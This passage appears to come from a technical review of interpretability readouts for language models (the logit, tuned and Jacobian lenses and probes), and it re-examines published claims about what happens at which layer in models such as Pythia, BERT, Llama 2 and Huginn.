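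*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) examines a vision–language distinction in Chameleon-7B, a model that handles both images and text. A probe for the distinction had perfect accuracy at all 32 layers, but interventions had their effect around layer 5. Even perfect accuracy therefore gave no information about where the model uses the distinction.

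A similar gap can appear during training. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, trained probes on eight checkpoints of each of six Pythia models. The probes were nearly perfect by step 1,000 of 143,000, when the largest model's own answers were still close to chance. At 43 of the 48 checkpoints, pushing the activations along the probe's direction had no more effect than pushing them in random directions. Probes that succeed so early are probably detecting the wording of the prompt, which the model has not yet learned to use.

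### Causal basis extraction

Belrose and colleagues adapted this kind of deletion to the tuned lens. A lens outputs a whole distribution over tokens, so there is no single property to delete. They first search for the directions that matter most to the lens, a procedure they call causal basis extraction. The influence of a direction v on a function f is

`σ(v; f) = average of D(f(h) ‖ f(h with v erased))`

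where f is the tuned lens at some layer and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To erase v, they set every vector's component along it to the average over the dataset. They find the direction with the largest influence, then the most influential one at right angles to it, and so on. Then they erase each direction from the model's own residual stream at that layer, let the remaining layers run, and measure how much the final output changes.

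At layer 18 of 24 in Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large influence on the lens but little on the model, as some should have if the lens relied heavily on information the model doesn't use.

Variance may explain part of the correlation. Erasing a direction along which activations barely vary has little effect on either the lens or the model, regardless of how each uses that direction. Layer 18 is also close to the output, so the lens has to approximate only six layers.

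A lens can pass this test and still give the answer before the model has computed it. Suppose the vector at layer 18 contains two facts, that the next word is a colour and that the planet in question is Mars, and the model combines them at layer 21. An affine lens can combine them at layer 18 by adding scores. Colour words gain from the first fact, words associated with Mars gain from the second, and "red" gains from both, so it scores highest. Erasing either fact changes both the lens's output and the model's, so the test shows that the same directions matter to both, even though the lens produces the answer three layers early.

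### Stimulus-response alignment

Two outputs can be equally sensitive to a direction and still respond to it differently. Belrose and colleagues' other test therefore compares how the outputs move. With q for the lens's distribution and p for the model's, they edit the activations and record for every token

`stimulus(v) = log q_after(v) − log q_before(v)`

`response(v) = log p_after(v) − log p_before(v)`

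They subtract the average from each list and take the cosine similarity between the two, giving more weight to tokens that had a higher probability in the model's output before the edit. The result is 1 if the edit shifts the odds between tokens in the same proportions in both outputs, and −1 if it shifts them in opposite directions.

The edit replaces the activation's values along the ten most influential directions with values from another text, one token position at a time. On Pythia 160M, alignment was higher in later layers, and somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens throughout.

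This test is harder to pass than matching the model's predictions on ordinary text, because it separates features that normally occur together. If the lens inferred "red" from a feature that accompanies the one the model uses, changing that feature would change the lens's prediction but not the model's. But cosine similarity ignores the size of a change, so an edit that doubles the odds of "red" in the lens and raises them by one percent in the model can still score 1. The test also covers only ten directions per layer, chosen for their importance to the lens, so it can miss features that only the model uses.

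It can't detect an early answer either. In the Mars example, replacing Mars with Neptune at layer 18 would move both outputs from "red" towards "blue".

### The tuned lens skips to the answer

Detecting early answers requires prompts where the intermediate step is known and differs from the next word. The Jacobian lens found the unspoken concept best on all six of Gurnee and colleagues' sets of such prompts. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step facts and word associations, and substantial for multilingual prompts, arithmetic, rhyme planning and typos.

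The tuned lens came last overall and recovered almost none of the concepts in the association and rhyme sets. In those two sets, the researchers read the lens at a full stop or a line break, where the next token has little to do with the concept. On one rhyming prompt, the lens mostly returned whitespace.

The comparison puts the tuned lens at a disadvantage by design, because the target concept was never the next token. On the two-step prompt about Mars, the lens ranked "red", its predicted output, first from layer 38 onward. The intermediate step, "Mars", still appeared in some layers, but at lower ranks.

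Gurnee and colleagues then tested whether the model uses each lens's directions. On the two-step prompts, erasing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate concept changed the output distribution about twice as much as erasing the logit lens's or the tuned lens's direction.

They also swapped concepts. For two tokens with lens directions v_s and v_t, they put the directions side by side in a matrix V and compute

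`c = V⁺h`

`h_new = h + V(swap(c) − c)`

where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, c holds the activation's two coordinates along the directions, and "swap" exchanges them. If an activation has coordinates of 5 for "spider" and 1 for "ant", it ends up with 1 and 5, and everything outside those two directions stays the same. Asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model then answers 6 instead of 8. In the main test, on 50 two-step prompts, Jacobian lens swaps produced the expected new answer 54 percent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In a comparison on the same three models, swaps along the other lenses' directions worked substantially less often.

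The swaps also provide evidence about timing that the readouts couldn't. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier in the network than swapping the answer. If the model had been using "red" since layer 38, swapping the answer should have worked from about that layer. This supports Gurnee and colleagues' view that the tuned lens predicts the answer before the model uses it. The evidence isn't conclusive, because they swapped the answer along the Jacobian lens's direction, and an early copy could lie along a different one.

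### Is correlation the reason?

Gurnee and colleagues blame the tuned lens's training objective, which they call correlational rather than causal. The objective rewards the lens for matching the model's output, so the lens can use anything that predicts the output, including features that don't affect it.

A standard result, Stein's lemma, shows when this distinction matters. If x follows a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, and g is a smooth function of x, then

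`average of ∇g(x) = Σ⁻¹ · average of g(x)(x − μ)`

The left side is an average derivative, as in the Jacobian lens. The right side gives the weights that linear regression would find, and linear regression is a rough stand-in for how the tuned lens is trained. So if activations were Gaussian and the output depended only on the vector being read, the causal and correlational fits would be the same.

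Neither condition holds in a real model. The output also depends on vectors at other positions, which attention brings in later. If "Mars" is stored earlier in the text and has not yet reached the last position, a hint at the last position may predict the output "red" without affecting it. A regression would use the hint, but an average derivative would give it no weight.

The template lens, a method from the same paper, helps check this explanation. Gurnee and colleagues build a direction for a word by averaging the activations just before the word would appear in many passages, subtracting the average for other words, and multiplying by the inverse covariance. This is essentially the right side of Stein's lemma, so the template lens is a correlational fit. Like the tuned lens, it sometimes skipped to the answer in early layers.

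Swaps along template directions, however, worked about as well as Jacobian lens swaps for single-token concepts, slightly better on one set of prompts and slightly worse on another. A correlational fit can evidently find directions that the model uses. The logit lens, which has no training objective, also did no better than the tuned lens when Gurnee and colleagues erased directions on two-step prompts. So their explanation accounts well for why the tuned lens shows the answer too early, but not for why its directions have weaker effects.

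The Jacobian lens also counts effects on later tokens, but this doesn't seem to explain its advantage. Gurnee and colleagues report that their qualitative results hold for a version that counts only effects at the current position.

### What the Jacobian lens misses

A first-order average can miss a feature that the model uses. If a feature raises the score of "yes" on half of all prompts and lowers it equally on the other half, its average derivative is zero, even if the model relies on it strongly in every prompt.

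*MicroLens* (2026) reports a case where the Jacobian lens misses a word that is certainly there. On two kinds of factual lookup, Jacobian lens swaps made the model give the new entity's answer for 73 and 45 percent of pairs, compared with 2 and 16 percent for the logit lens. But on prompts that ask for the opposite of a word, only one of 100 Jacobian lens swaps worked. At the position of "comfortable" in Gemma 3 4B, the lens returned formatting tokens, and after the swap the model still answered "uncomfortable". A researcher relying on the failed swaps would have wrongly concluded that the model doesn't use the original word to find its opposite.

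The success of Gurnee and colleagues' swaps also varied a lot by subject. They succeeded in 42 of 48 trials with countries but in none of 48 with number words unless the researchers doubled the strength. The swaps failed mostly on concepts that were only weakly present in the lens before the swap. The model may handle small numbers in a way the lens can't read, or may represent them along directions that don't match the number tokens.

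A word's presence in the Jacobian lens does not show that the model uses it for the task at hand. Given a Spanish passage, the lens showed "Spanish" whether the model had to name the language, name an author who wrote in it, or continue the text. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the model's answers in the first two tasks, but in the third it kept writing fluent Spanish.

The reverse happened when the model had to continue a passage with lines of a fixed width. It broke the lines in about the right place, so it must have tracked their length, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When asked directly for the line length, the model gave it, and numbers appeared in the lens at many positions.

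These weaknesses make the first third of the network hard to interpret. The Jacobian lens's output there is mostly noise, and Gurnee and colleagues do not determine whether the early layers hold nothing the model could put into words or whether the lens fails to read what they hold.

They did find a change at about the same depth without using the lens. They fed the model blends of two country names, such as 60 percent of one name's input vector and 40 percent of the other's, and measured which country the activation at each layer was closer to. In early layers, the activation shifted gradually with the blend. From around layer 38 of 100, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly as the blend changed.

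Something in the model probably changes near layer 38. But the early activations clearly carry information about the country, because they follow the blend, even though the lens ranks neither country highly in the lowest layers. So a concept may first appear in the Jacobian lens at layer 38 only because the lens starts to work there.

### What an intervention shows about timing

Adding a direction to the residual stream shows less about timing than removing one. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) benchmarked additions in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, before the Jacobian lens existed. They compared the logit lens, the tuned lens, linear probes and sparse autoencoders (networks that split activations into learned features) on four models and 210 open-ended prompts. For the lenses, they raised a concept's score above that of every other token, converted the scores back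 into an activation, and checked whether the model's text mentioned the concept. The logit lens generally did best on simple concepts, though the edits often made the text less coherent than asking for the concept in the prompt did. Barez and colleagues describe the logit lens and tuned lens as largely useless for intervention, which is hard to reconcile with this result.

A successful push shows that later layers pass the added direction on to the output, but it doesn't show that the model had put anything there itself. In *MicroLens*, pushing along the logit lens's direction made the target word the top prediction for at least 90 percent of items from layer 6 to 8 onward, on every task. This doesn't show that the model has its answer by layer 8, because the researchers chose the target word, and the residual stream can carry an added vector to the unembedding from almost any depth. With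 the Jacobian lens's directions, the same push reached 90 percent only at layers 22 to 30, so the depth at which pushing works also depends on the readout.

Erasing or swapping is more informative because it acts on information that must already be there. If erasing the direction for "Mars" at layer 45 changes the answer, but erasing random directions of the same size doesn't, then the model had information along that direction by layer 45 and later layers needed it. The information may have appeared much earlier, and the layer that uses it may come much later.

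Erasing a direction may have no effect for several reasons. The information may not have arrived yet, the model may already have used it, or later layers may rebuild it, as they did in BERT. The direction may also be wrong because the readout that supplied it was undertrained. Many of Gurnee and colleagues' swaps act at every position and across a band of layers, which makes it harder for the model to restore the original concept. However, these swaps can't show which layers within the band use the concept.

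Repeating a single-layer intervention at every depth gives better evidence. Gurnee and colleagues did this for the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 in Claude Opus 4.5, where the Jacobian lens shows 21, then 42, then 49. For each intermediate value, they took the average activation over prompts where that value was some other number, subtracted the average over prompts where it had its true value, and added the difference at one layer. This intervention doesn't use the lens's directions. Changing the 21 altered the final answer only around layer 71 of 100. Changing the 42 worked around layer 79, and changing the 49 worked only in the last few layers.

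It is plausible that below layer 71 the model has not yet worked out the first sum at that position, and that above it the multiplication has already used the result. The lens showed the three numbers reaching the top at about the same depths. Because the two methods are so different, their agreement is much stronger evidence than either result alone, but it covers only one kind of arithmetic in one model.

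For most concepts, researchers have to get the direction they erase from a readout. Suppose erasing "Mars" changes the answer at layer 45 but not at layer 40. That supports the claim that "Mars" is in use by layer 45. To claim that "Mars" wasn't there at layer 40, the researcher would also have to show that the direction erased at that layer was the right one. A probe or lens trained on too little data could easily have supplied the wrong one.

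## Four published claims about depth, re-examined

The faults of readouts bear on four published claims about depth: that language models start by guessing common words, that BERT's layers follow the order of a classical language-processing pipeline, that Llama 2 passes through English before producing other languages, and that a model that repeats its layers shows little sign of hidden step-by-step reasoning.

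### Common words in the early layers

Gupta and colleagues cut Wikipedia paragraphs at random points and gave the beginnings to four models. At every layer, they recorded the tuned lens's top prediction for the next token. In Pythia-6.9B, more than 75 percent of the top predictions at the first layer were among the ten most common tokens in Wikipedia, compared with about 33 percent of the model's final predictions. The largest GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B showed a similar trend.

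Most of these early predictions change in later layers. In Pythia-6.9B, about 80 percent of the first layer's common-token predictions differ from the model's final choice, as do nearly all its predictions of tokens outside the 1,000 most common. Gupta and colleagues conclude that models make statistical guesses before they have gathered the context and the relevant facts, and revise them later. They point out that a common token is the best possible guess when there is no information about a text.

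The logit lens shows nothing of the kind. Its early top predictions come mostly from the tens of thousands of tokens outside the commonest thousand. Gupta and colleagues put this down to the logit lens's known failure in early layers, which is reasonable, but it leaves the tuned lens as the main evidence that the guesses exist. And a tuned lens could produce them by itself. Suppose a lens can extract nothing from a layer and returns the same distribution q for every text. If p is the model's final distribution for one text and p̄ is the average over all texts, the lens's loss is

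`average D(p‖q) = average D(p‖p̄) + D(p̄‖q)`

Training can change only the last term, the marginal bias, which is zero when q equals p̄. The best such lens therefore returns the average frequencies, which contain no information about the activations.

If "the" had the highest average probability, at 5 percent, this lens would rank it first every time, and the share of common tokens among its top predictions would be 100 percent. The real lens's share is lower, so it uses something from the first layer, most likely the identity of the current token. A lens that used only the current token would also predict mostly common words.

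### Do the controls rule out the lens?

Gupta and colleagues considered whether the lens might be responsible. In one check on Pythia-6.9B, they averaged the probability of each token over many texts, at four middle layers and at the output. The tuned lens's averages matched those at the output, while the logit lens gave common tokens far too little probability in early layers. They concluded that the tuned lens doesn't put extra probability on common tokens.

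That is true of the averages, but a lens that ignored the activations would pass the same check. The result is also hard to reconcile with the idea of an early guess. If common tokens have about the same average probability in early layers as at the output, the most common ones rank first more often in early layers because the lens's distribution varies less from text to text, not because the lens raises their average probability.

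They also argue that a fault in the lens would show up at every layer, because the lenses for all layers train on the same loss. This rules out a lens that favours common tokens everywhere, but not one that defaults to them when it can read little from a layer, which would happen mainly in the early layers.

For a more direct test, Gupta and colleagues retrained the lens and cut the contribution of "the" to the loss a thousandfold. The word makes up 4 to 5 percent of the text, and they meant the change to give it no more influence than a token ranked between 101st and 1,000th in frequency. In the early layers of Pythia-6.9B, "the" was still the second most frequent top prediction. They take this as evidence that the prediction comes from the activations.

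Their description fits two procedures, and neither would settle the matter. They may have multiplied the term for "the" in the divergence by a thousandth. If each token v has weight w(v) in the loss, the loss is lowest when

`q(v) is proportional to w(v) p(v)`

A lens near this minimum would give "the" about a thousandth of its proper probability and almost never rank it first, even at layers where the model's prediction is easy to read. If "the" stayed near the top after this change, the retrained lens was far from its optimum.

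Or they may have dropped nearly all the positions where "the" was the next word. But the lens is trained on the model's whole distribution, so it still learns about "the" from the remaining positions. Suppose the model gives "the" a probability of 50 percent where it really comes next, which is 5 percent of positions, and 2.6 percent elsewhere. Its average probability is then about 5 percent before those positions are dropped and 2.6 percent after. That could easily keep "the" among the most likely tokens, in which case a lens that ignored the activations would still favour it.

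A simpler control would be to fit one lens with only an offset and another on the embedding layer, then compare each lens's share of common tokens with the 75 percent. If the embedding lens gave about the same figure, the first layer's "guess" would be only what an affine map can predict from the current word. Some indirect support for this explanation comes from another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, where Gurnee and colleagues traced the tuned lens's advantage in the first third of the model to its offset.

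### What the patching tested

Gupta and colleagues also ran an experiment that doesn't depend on the lens, but it tests a different claim. They say that on questions with fixed options, the model first collects the valid options among its top tokens and then chooses between them. They used activation patching to copy the vector at the answer position of a sentiment question into a multiple-choice question at the same layer. The model still answered with one of the letters A to D after a patch in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" after a patch in a late layer.

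They compared the layer where this switch happened with the first layer where the tuned lens's top tokens were exactly the permitted options. The two agreed on the largest GPT-2, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 2 7B. On Llama 3 8B, the lens put the transition too late, probably because the criterion required an exact match. In one sentiment example, the lens's top two tokens at layer 28 of 32 were still "positive" and "neutral", and "neutral" wasn't a permitted answer, although the right kind of word had appeared many layers earlier.

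The patching results support the two-stage account of these tasks, but they don't test whether the first layer predicts "the" in ordinary text. A comparable test of the frequency claim would erase from an early layer the direction that the lens decodes as "the" and check whether the model's final probability for "the" falls.

The same doubt applies to their finding that function words settle early. Their evidence is that at layer 10 the lens's top prediction is almost twice as likely to match the final token for function words and punctuation as for nouns, verbs and adjectives. But a lens that predicted "the" on every text would be right from layer 1 whenever the final token was "the", and always wrong on nouns.

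The results on facts are less vulnerable to this problem, because the answers are rarely common words. When Pythia-6.9B produced a three-token answer, such as "New York City", the first token became the top prediction around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. This may be partly because "York" is easy to predict from "New" alone. The prompts also differ between tokens. For two-token answers, the comparison uses 353 prompts for the first token and 2,085 for the second, so it doesn't compare tokens within the same answers. The first token of a multi-token fact also took more layers than a single-token fact, but that difference disappeared when the model recalled the wrong fact.

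A tuned lens gets little more than common words out of the first layers, and most of its predictions there change in later layers. We still don't know whether the model itself predicts common words at that depth.

### BERT and the classical pipeline

Older language software worked in stages. It labelled the parts of speech, parsed the grammar, found the names, worked out who did what to whom, and finally linked pronouns and other mentions to the things they refer to (coreference). In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) argued that BERT's layers handle these tasks in much the same order.

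They froze BERT and trained probes for eight labelling tasks. Each probe saw only the vectors of the words it had to label, so any information about the rest of the sentence had to come from BERT. Information may be spread over several layers, so they gave the probe a weighted sum of all layers up to layer ℓ and measured how much the last one added:

`Δ(ℓ) = score with layers 0 to ℓ − score with layers 0 to ℓ−1`

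`expected layer = Σ ℓ Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ)`

where the sums start at layer 1. Parts of speech had the lowest expected layer, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The order was similar in the 12-layer and 24-layer versions of BERT.

The expected layer is an average, so it can fall on a layer where the score doesn't improve. If a task gains 8 points at layer 1 and 2 points at layer 11, its expected layer is 3. Entity labelling in BERT is somewhat like this, with many examples solved at layer 1 and others spread over the later layers. A second measure, the weight that a probe with access to every layer gives to each one, places the same tasks at much higher layers. In the 24-layer model, most of the gains in score come in layers 1 to 7, while the weights concentrate in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues think the early gains come from easy cases that a probe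 can guess from shallow cues. The two measures put the tasks in the same order but at different layers.

Some gains were negative in the last one or two layers, which Tenney and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Adding a layer can't raise the lowest loss the probe could reach, so a clear drop in score suggests excess loss. Excess loss probably affects some of the positive gains too. The tasks also come from four different datasets, so the probes may be closer to their best performance on some tasks than on others.

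Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, reproduced the original results on the 12-layer model but challenged their interpretation. They suspected that the order depended partly on the context length, their term for how far apart the relevant words were in each dataset. For a name, this is the length of the name, and for a grammatical relation, it is the length of text that the two related parts span. For relations between words, the expected layer rose as the researchers included longer examples.

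Differences in length can reverse the apparent order of two tasks, as an invented example shows. Suppose dependencies have an expected layer of 3 when short and 6 when long, and entities have one of 4 when short and 7 when long. Dependencies come earlier at either length. But if 80 percent of the dependencies are long and 80 percent of the entities are short, the averages are 5.4 and 4.6, and dependencies seem to come later. Slobodkin and colleagues found this pattern in BERT. Dependencies had a lower expected layer than entities in every range of lengths, but the order reversed when they compared dependencies of context length 9 or more to entities of length 3 to 5.

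Varying the mix of context lengths for each of seven tasks can produce 196 different orders. This is a serious problem for citing any one order as a fact about BERT. But 196 is only about 4 percent of the 5,040 possible orders, so context length doesn't make the order arbitrary. Parts of speech weren't among the seven tasks, so this result doesn't affect their place at the start of the pipeline.

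Evidence suggests that the rough order isn't specific to English BERT. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found approximately the same pipeline in a Dutch model and in multilingual BERT, although the most informative layers came earlier in the multilingual model. A closer analysis of parts of speech showed that the information was spread across more layers than the peak suggested. Conditional probing later gave a similar result for RoBERTa.

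Tenney and colleagues acknowledged the usual limits of probing and gave examples of BERT departing from the pipeline. In a sentence about a baseball player who "smoked Toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled "Toronto" as a city. They changed the label to an organisation, the team, after identifying "Toronto" as the thing being "smoked", a step that comes after entity labelling in the classical order.

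On ordinary datasets, probes need fewer BERT layers on average for local grammar than for coreference. This doesn't show that BERT completes one task before starting the next, and the order of tasks in the middle depends on the examples.

### English inside Llama 2

About 90 percent of Llama 2's training text is English. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) tested whether the model uses English as an intermediate step when neither the prompt nor the answer is in English. In one task, the prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by a fifth French word, such as "fleur", for the model to translate. The researchers chose words whose Chinese and English translations were each a single token, and used the logit lens to track the probabilities of both.

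In the first half of the network, neither the English word ("flower") nor the Chinese word had noticeable probability. The English word's probability rose sharply around the middle and then declined, and the Chinese word's overtook it in the last few layers. The pattern held for models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. When the task was only to repeat a Chinese word, the Chinese word's probability rose alongside the English word's.

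Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens. Its training target is the final output, which here is Chinese, so it would learn to turn an English intermediate state into a Chinese prediction. In their words, training would "optimize away" the signal they were looking for. The argument is sound, and Gurnee and colleagues later saw the tuned lens skip intermediate steps in a similar way. But the same argument means that a Chinese reading from the tuned lens couldn't count against the claim.

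In the first half of the network, the untuned lens's distribution has an entropy of about 14 bits, close to the 15 bits of a uniform guess over Llama 2's vocabulary. We would expect this from a lens that can't decode the layer, so it isn't evidence that the word is absent. The English phase is harder to dismiss, because an untrained lens can't learn that "flower" translates "fleur", so the meaning must be in the activations.

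It is less clear whether the middle-layer vectors also encode the language. Suppose a middle-layer vector fits "flower" and its Chinese equivalent equally well, but the average vector at that layer adds 3 nats to the score of every English token. The lens would favour "flower" over the Chinese word by 20 to 1. Wendler and colleagues' map of the activations suggests that the middle layers raise the scores of English tokens as a group, along with that of the correct word. Measuring marginal bias separately for each language would show how much of the English phase comes from this group-wide increase.

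Their interpretation already allows for this. They measured the share of each vector that lies in directions affecting token scores and found that this share stayed low until the last layers. They therefore suggest that the middle layers hold concepts rather than English words, and that these concepts lie closer to English tokens than to tokens in other languages because of the training data. On this view, it is too strong to say that Llama 2 thinks in English.

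Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied several readouts to the same activations in up to 12 models. On open-ended questions in languages other than English, the logit lens gave English a large share of the probability, while the tuned lens favoured the language of the task. For a third method, which used no vocabulary, they fitted one cluster of activations per language at each layer and checked which cluster a new activation resembled. This method also gave English less weight than the logit lens did, and it showed languages mixing earlier in the network.

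These results show that a percentage for "how much English" a layer contains has no meaning unless we specify the readout used to measure it. They don't refute the English phase, because the tuned lens was bound to favour the output language, and the clusters may detect the language of the text the model has just read, which it can represent while preparing an answer in some other form.

Comparing models with the same readout is more informative. Using the logit lens on translation prompts, Bayazit and colleagues found the strongest English phase in Llama 2, a weaker one in Aya-23 and the weakest in Apertus, which is the most multilingual of the three. *OpenSeal* (2026) compared two 7-billion-parameter models, one trained on multilingual text and the other only on parallel text. English dominated around layer 24 in both, but its probability was generally lower in the multilingual model. This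 fits the idea that the English phase comes from the training data, though the lens may also fit some models better than others.

The best later evidence comes from an intervention by Qian and Scherrer (2026), who studied translation in Gemma 3 4B, a 34-layer model, in *Language Defaults Before Content*. They took the vector at the last position of a prompt that the model translates well and inserted it into a run on the same sentence but with different languages, which the model translates badly. As controls, they used vectors from other sentences and averages over many sentences.

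When the donor run was translating into English, patching before layer 15 had almost no effect. Patching at layer 15 raised the score against the English reference translation by 8 points out of 100. Patching at layer 16 raised it by 28.5 points, and most outputs switched to English. A donor from an unrelated sentence worked just as well, so at this depth the patch transferred the language but not the content. From layer 17, the matching donor did better than the unrelated one, so content had started to transfer. When the donor run was translating into other languages, the output language was settled only around layer 24. The same three stages appeared in Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B at different depths.

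Qian and Scherrer describe the first stage as an English default. The evidence is that English can be transferred about eight layers earlier than other languages. This fits Wendler and colleagues' picture of content that exists before the output language is fixed, and it doesn't depend on a decoder. The experiment doesn't quite show that a French-to-Chinese translation passes through English, because the donor runs were already translating into English. Qian and Scherrer also found that adding a single direction could reproduce the English switch but sparse features from another readout couldn't, so a search limited to those features would have missed it.

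### Hidden reasoning in models that repeat their layers

Huginn-3.5B is a depth-recurrent model, which means it runs the same few layers many times before answering. It has two opening layers, four core layers that it repeats, and two closing layers called the coda. With 16 repetitions, a vector goes through 68 layers. Such a model might work through a problem step by step without writing the steps down. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, looked for such steps and found little evidence of them.

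They used the logit lens and a "coda lens", which runs the vector through the two closing layers before unembedding it. On arithmetic questions, the two lenses gave opposite results in the core. After the core's first layer, the logit lens returned mostly digits, while the coda lens returned words such as "answer" and "clarification". After the fourth layer, the logit lens returned words such as "unity" and "friendships", while the coda lens returned digits from the same vector.

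The coda's behaviour is easy to explain. In normal use it receives only the fourth layer's output, so applying it after the first layer gives it a kind of vector it didn't see in training. The logit lens results are harder to explain. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, found that on chat prompts the logit lens gave the true next token its highest probability after the core's last layer, where Lu and colleagues got nonsense. The different prompts might explain the discrepancy, as might a difference of one in how the two teams number the layers.

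To test for hidden steps, Lu and colleagues used questions such as 2 × 3 + 1, where the intermediate result is 6 and the answer is 7. If the model works in steps, the 6 should rise in the rankings before the 7. They kept 67 questions that the model answered correctly and whose intermediate result and answer were different single digits. The two digits rose together in the first few repetitions, with the answer usually ahead. Around the sixth repetition, the intermediate result briefly moved ahead on most questions, and they don't explain why.

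This test could easily miss hidden steps. For each lens, Lu and colleagues focused on the core layer whose readings best matched the final prediction, which favours the answer over the intermediate result, although plots for the other layers showed no steps either. They compared both digits with the word "the", but every example in the prompt had a single-digit answer, so all ten digits should rise early. A digit that plays no part in the question would have been a better baseline. They acknowledge that their results don't rule out hidden reasoning.

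Their strongest evidence uses no readout. When Huginn had to answer school mathematics problems from GSM8K directly, it got 3.1 percent right with 4 repetitions and 4.9 percent with 32. More repetitions brought no further improvement. When it could write out its reasoning, it reached 24.9 percent under the same strict scoring, so the repetitions don't replace written steps on these problems.

Wang and Reid then applied the Jacobian lens to Huginn. Their first lens mapped each layer to the end of the network, as in an ordinary model, but it worked only for the last couple of repetitions, so they fitted more lenses that mapped to earlier ones. When they prompted the model for the capital of the country famous for sushi, "Tokyo" ranked first at repetitions 14 and 15 with the lens aimed at the last repetition, and at repetitions 2 and 3 with the lens aimed at the fourth. Someone using only the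 first lens would have placed the answer about twelve repetitions too late.

This happens because the Jacobians over longer distances differ so much between prompts that they largely cancel in the average. More data wouldn't have corrected it. Each lens used 1,000 prompts, and lenses fitted separately for the eighth and twelfth repetitions were almost identical at the same distance from their targets, with a cosine similarity of 0.9991.

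The same fault produced a false trend when Wang and Reid counted how often a set of relevant concepts appeared in the lens at each depth. The concepts seemed to accumulate as the model ran when only four repetitions had targets, but with a target at every repetition, the count stayed between 31 and 44 over eleven successive repetitions and rose only at the coda.

Huginn therefore seems to reach some answers early and then keep them by relying on the prompt instead of storing them. The model feeds the encoded prompt back into the core at every repetition. When Wang and Reid cut off this input halfway through, the answer's median rank fell from 11 to 2,749 within one repetition and then to about 40,000, which is chance level. When they replaced it with another encoded prompt, the final answer changed in all 30 trials, even when they made the switch after the twelfth repetition.

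Huginn also did badly when a question needed an intermediate concept. Asked which currency the boot-shaped country used before 2002, it answered "the euro", and words for Italy or the lira hardly appeared in the lens at any depth. This result, from a different readout, supports Lu and colleagues' conclusion about Huginn, but the words may be missing because Huginn can rarely do two-step reasoning.

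The conclusion does not extend to every model of this kind. Ouro-2.6B, which runs its whole stack of 48 layers four times, correctly answered one riddle with "the Italian lira". As it ran, "Italy" appeared steadily more often in the lens readings, while "euro" peaked in the second loop and then declined. On a similar riddle, the readings showed only words such as "boots" and "footwear" in the first loop, and "Italy" appeared in the second. These readings come from lenses aimed at the end of each loop. A single lens aimed at the end of the network returned punctuation throughout the first three loops, so a researcher relying on it could have concluded that Ouro does nothing until the fourth.
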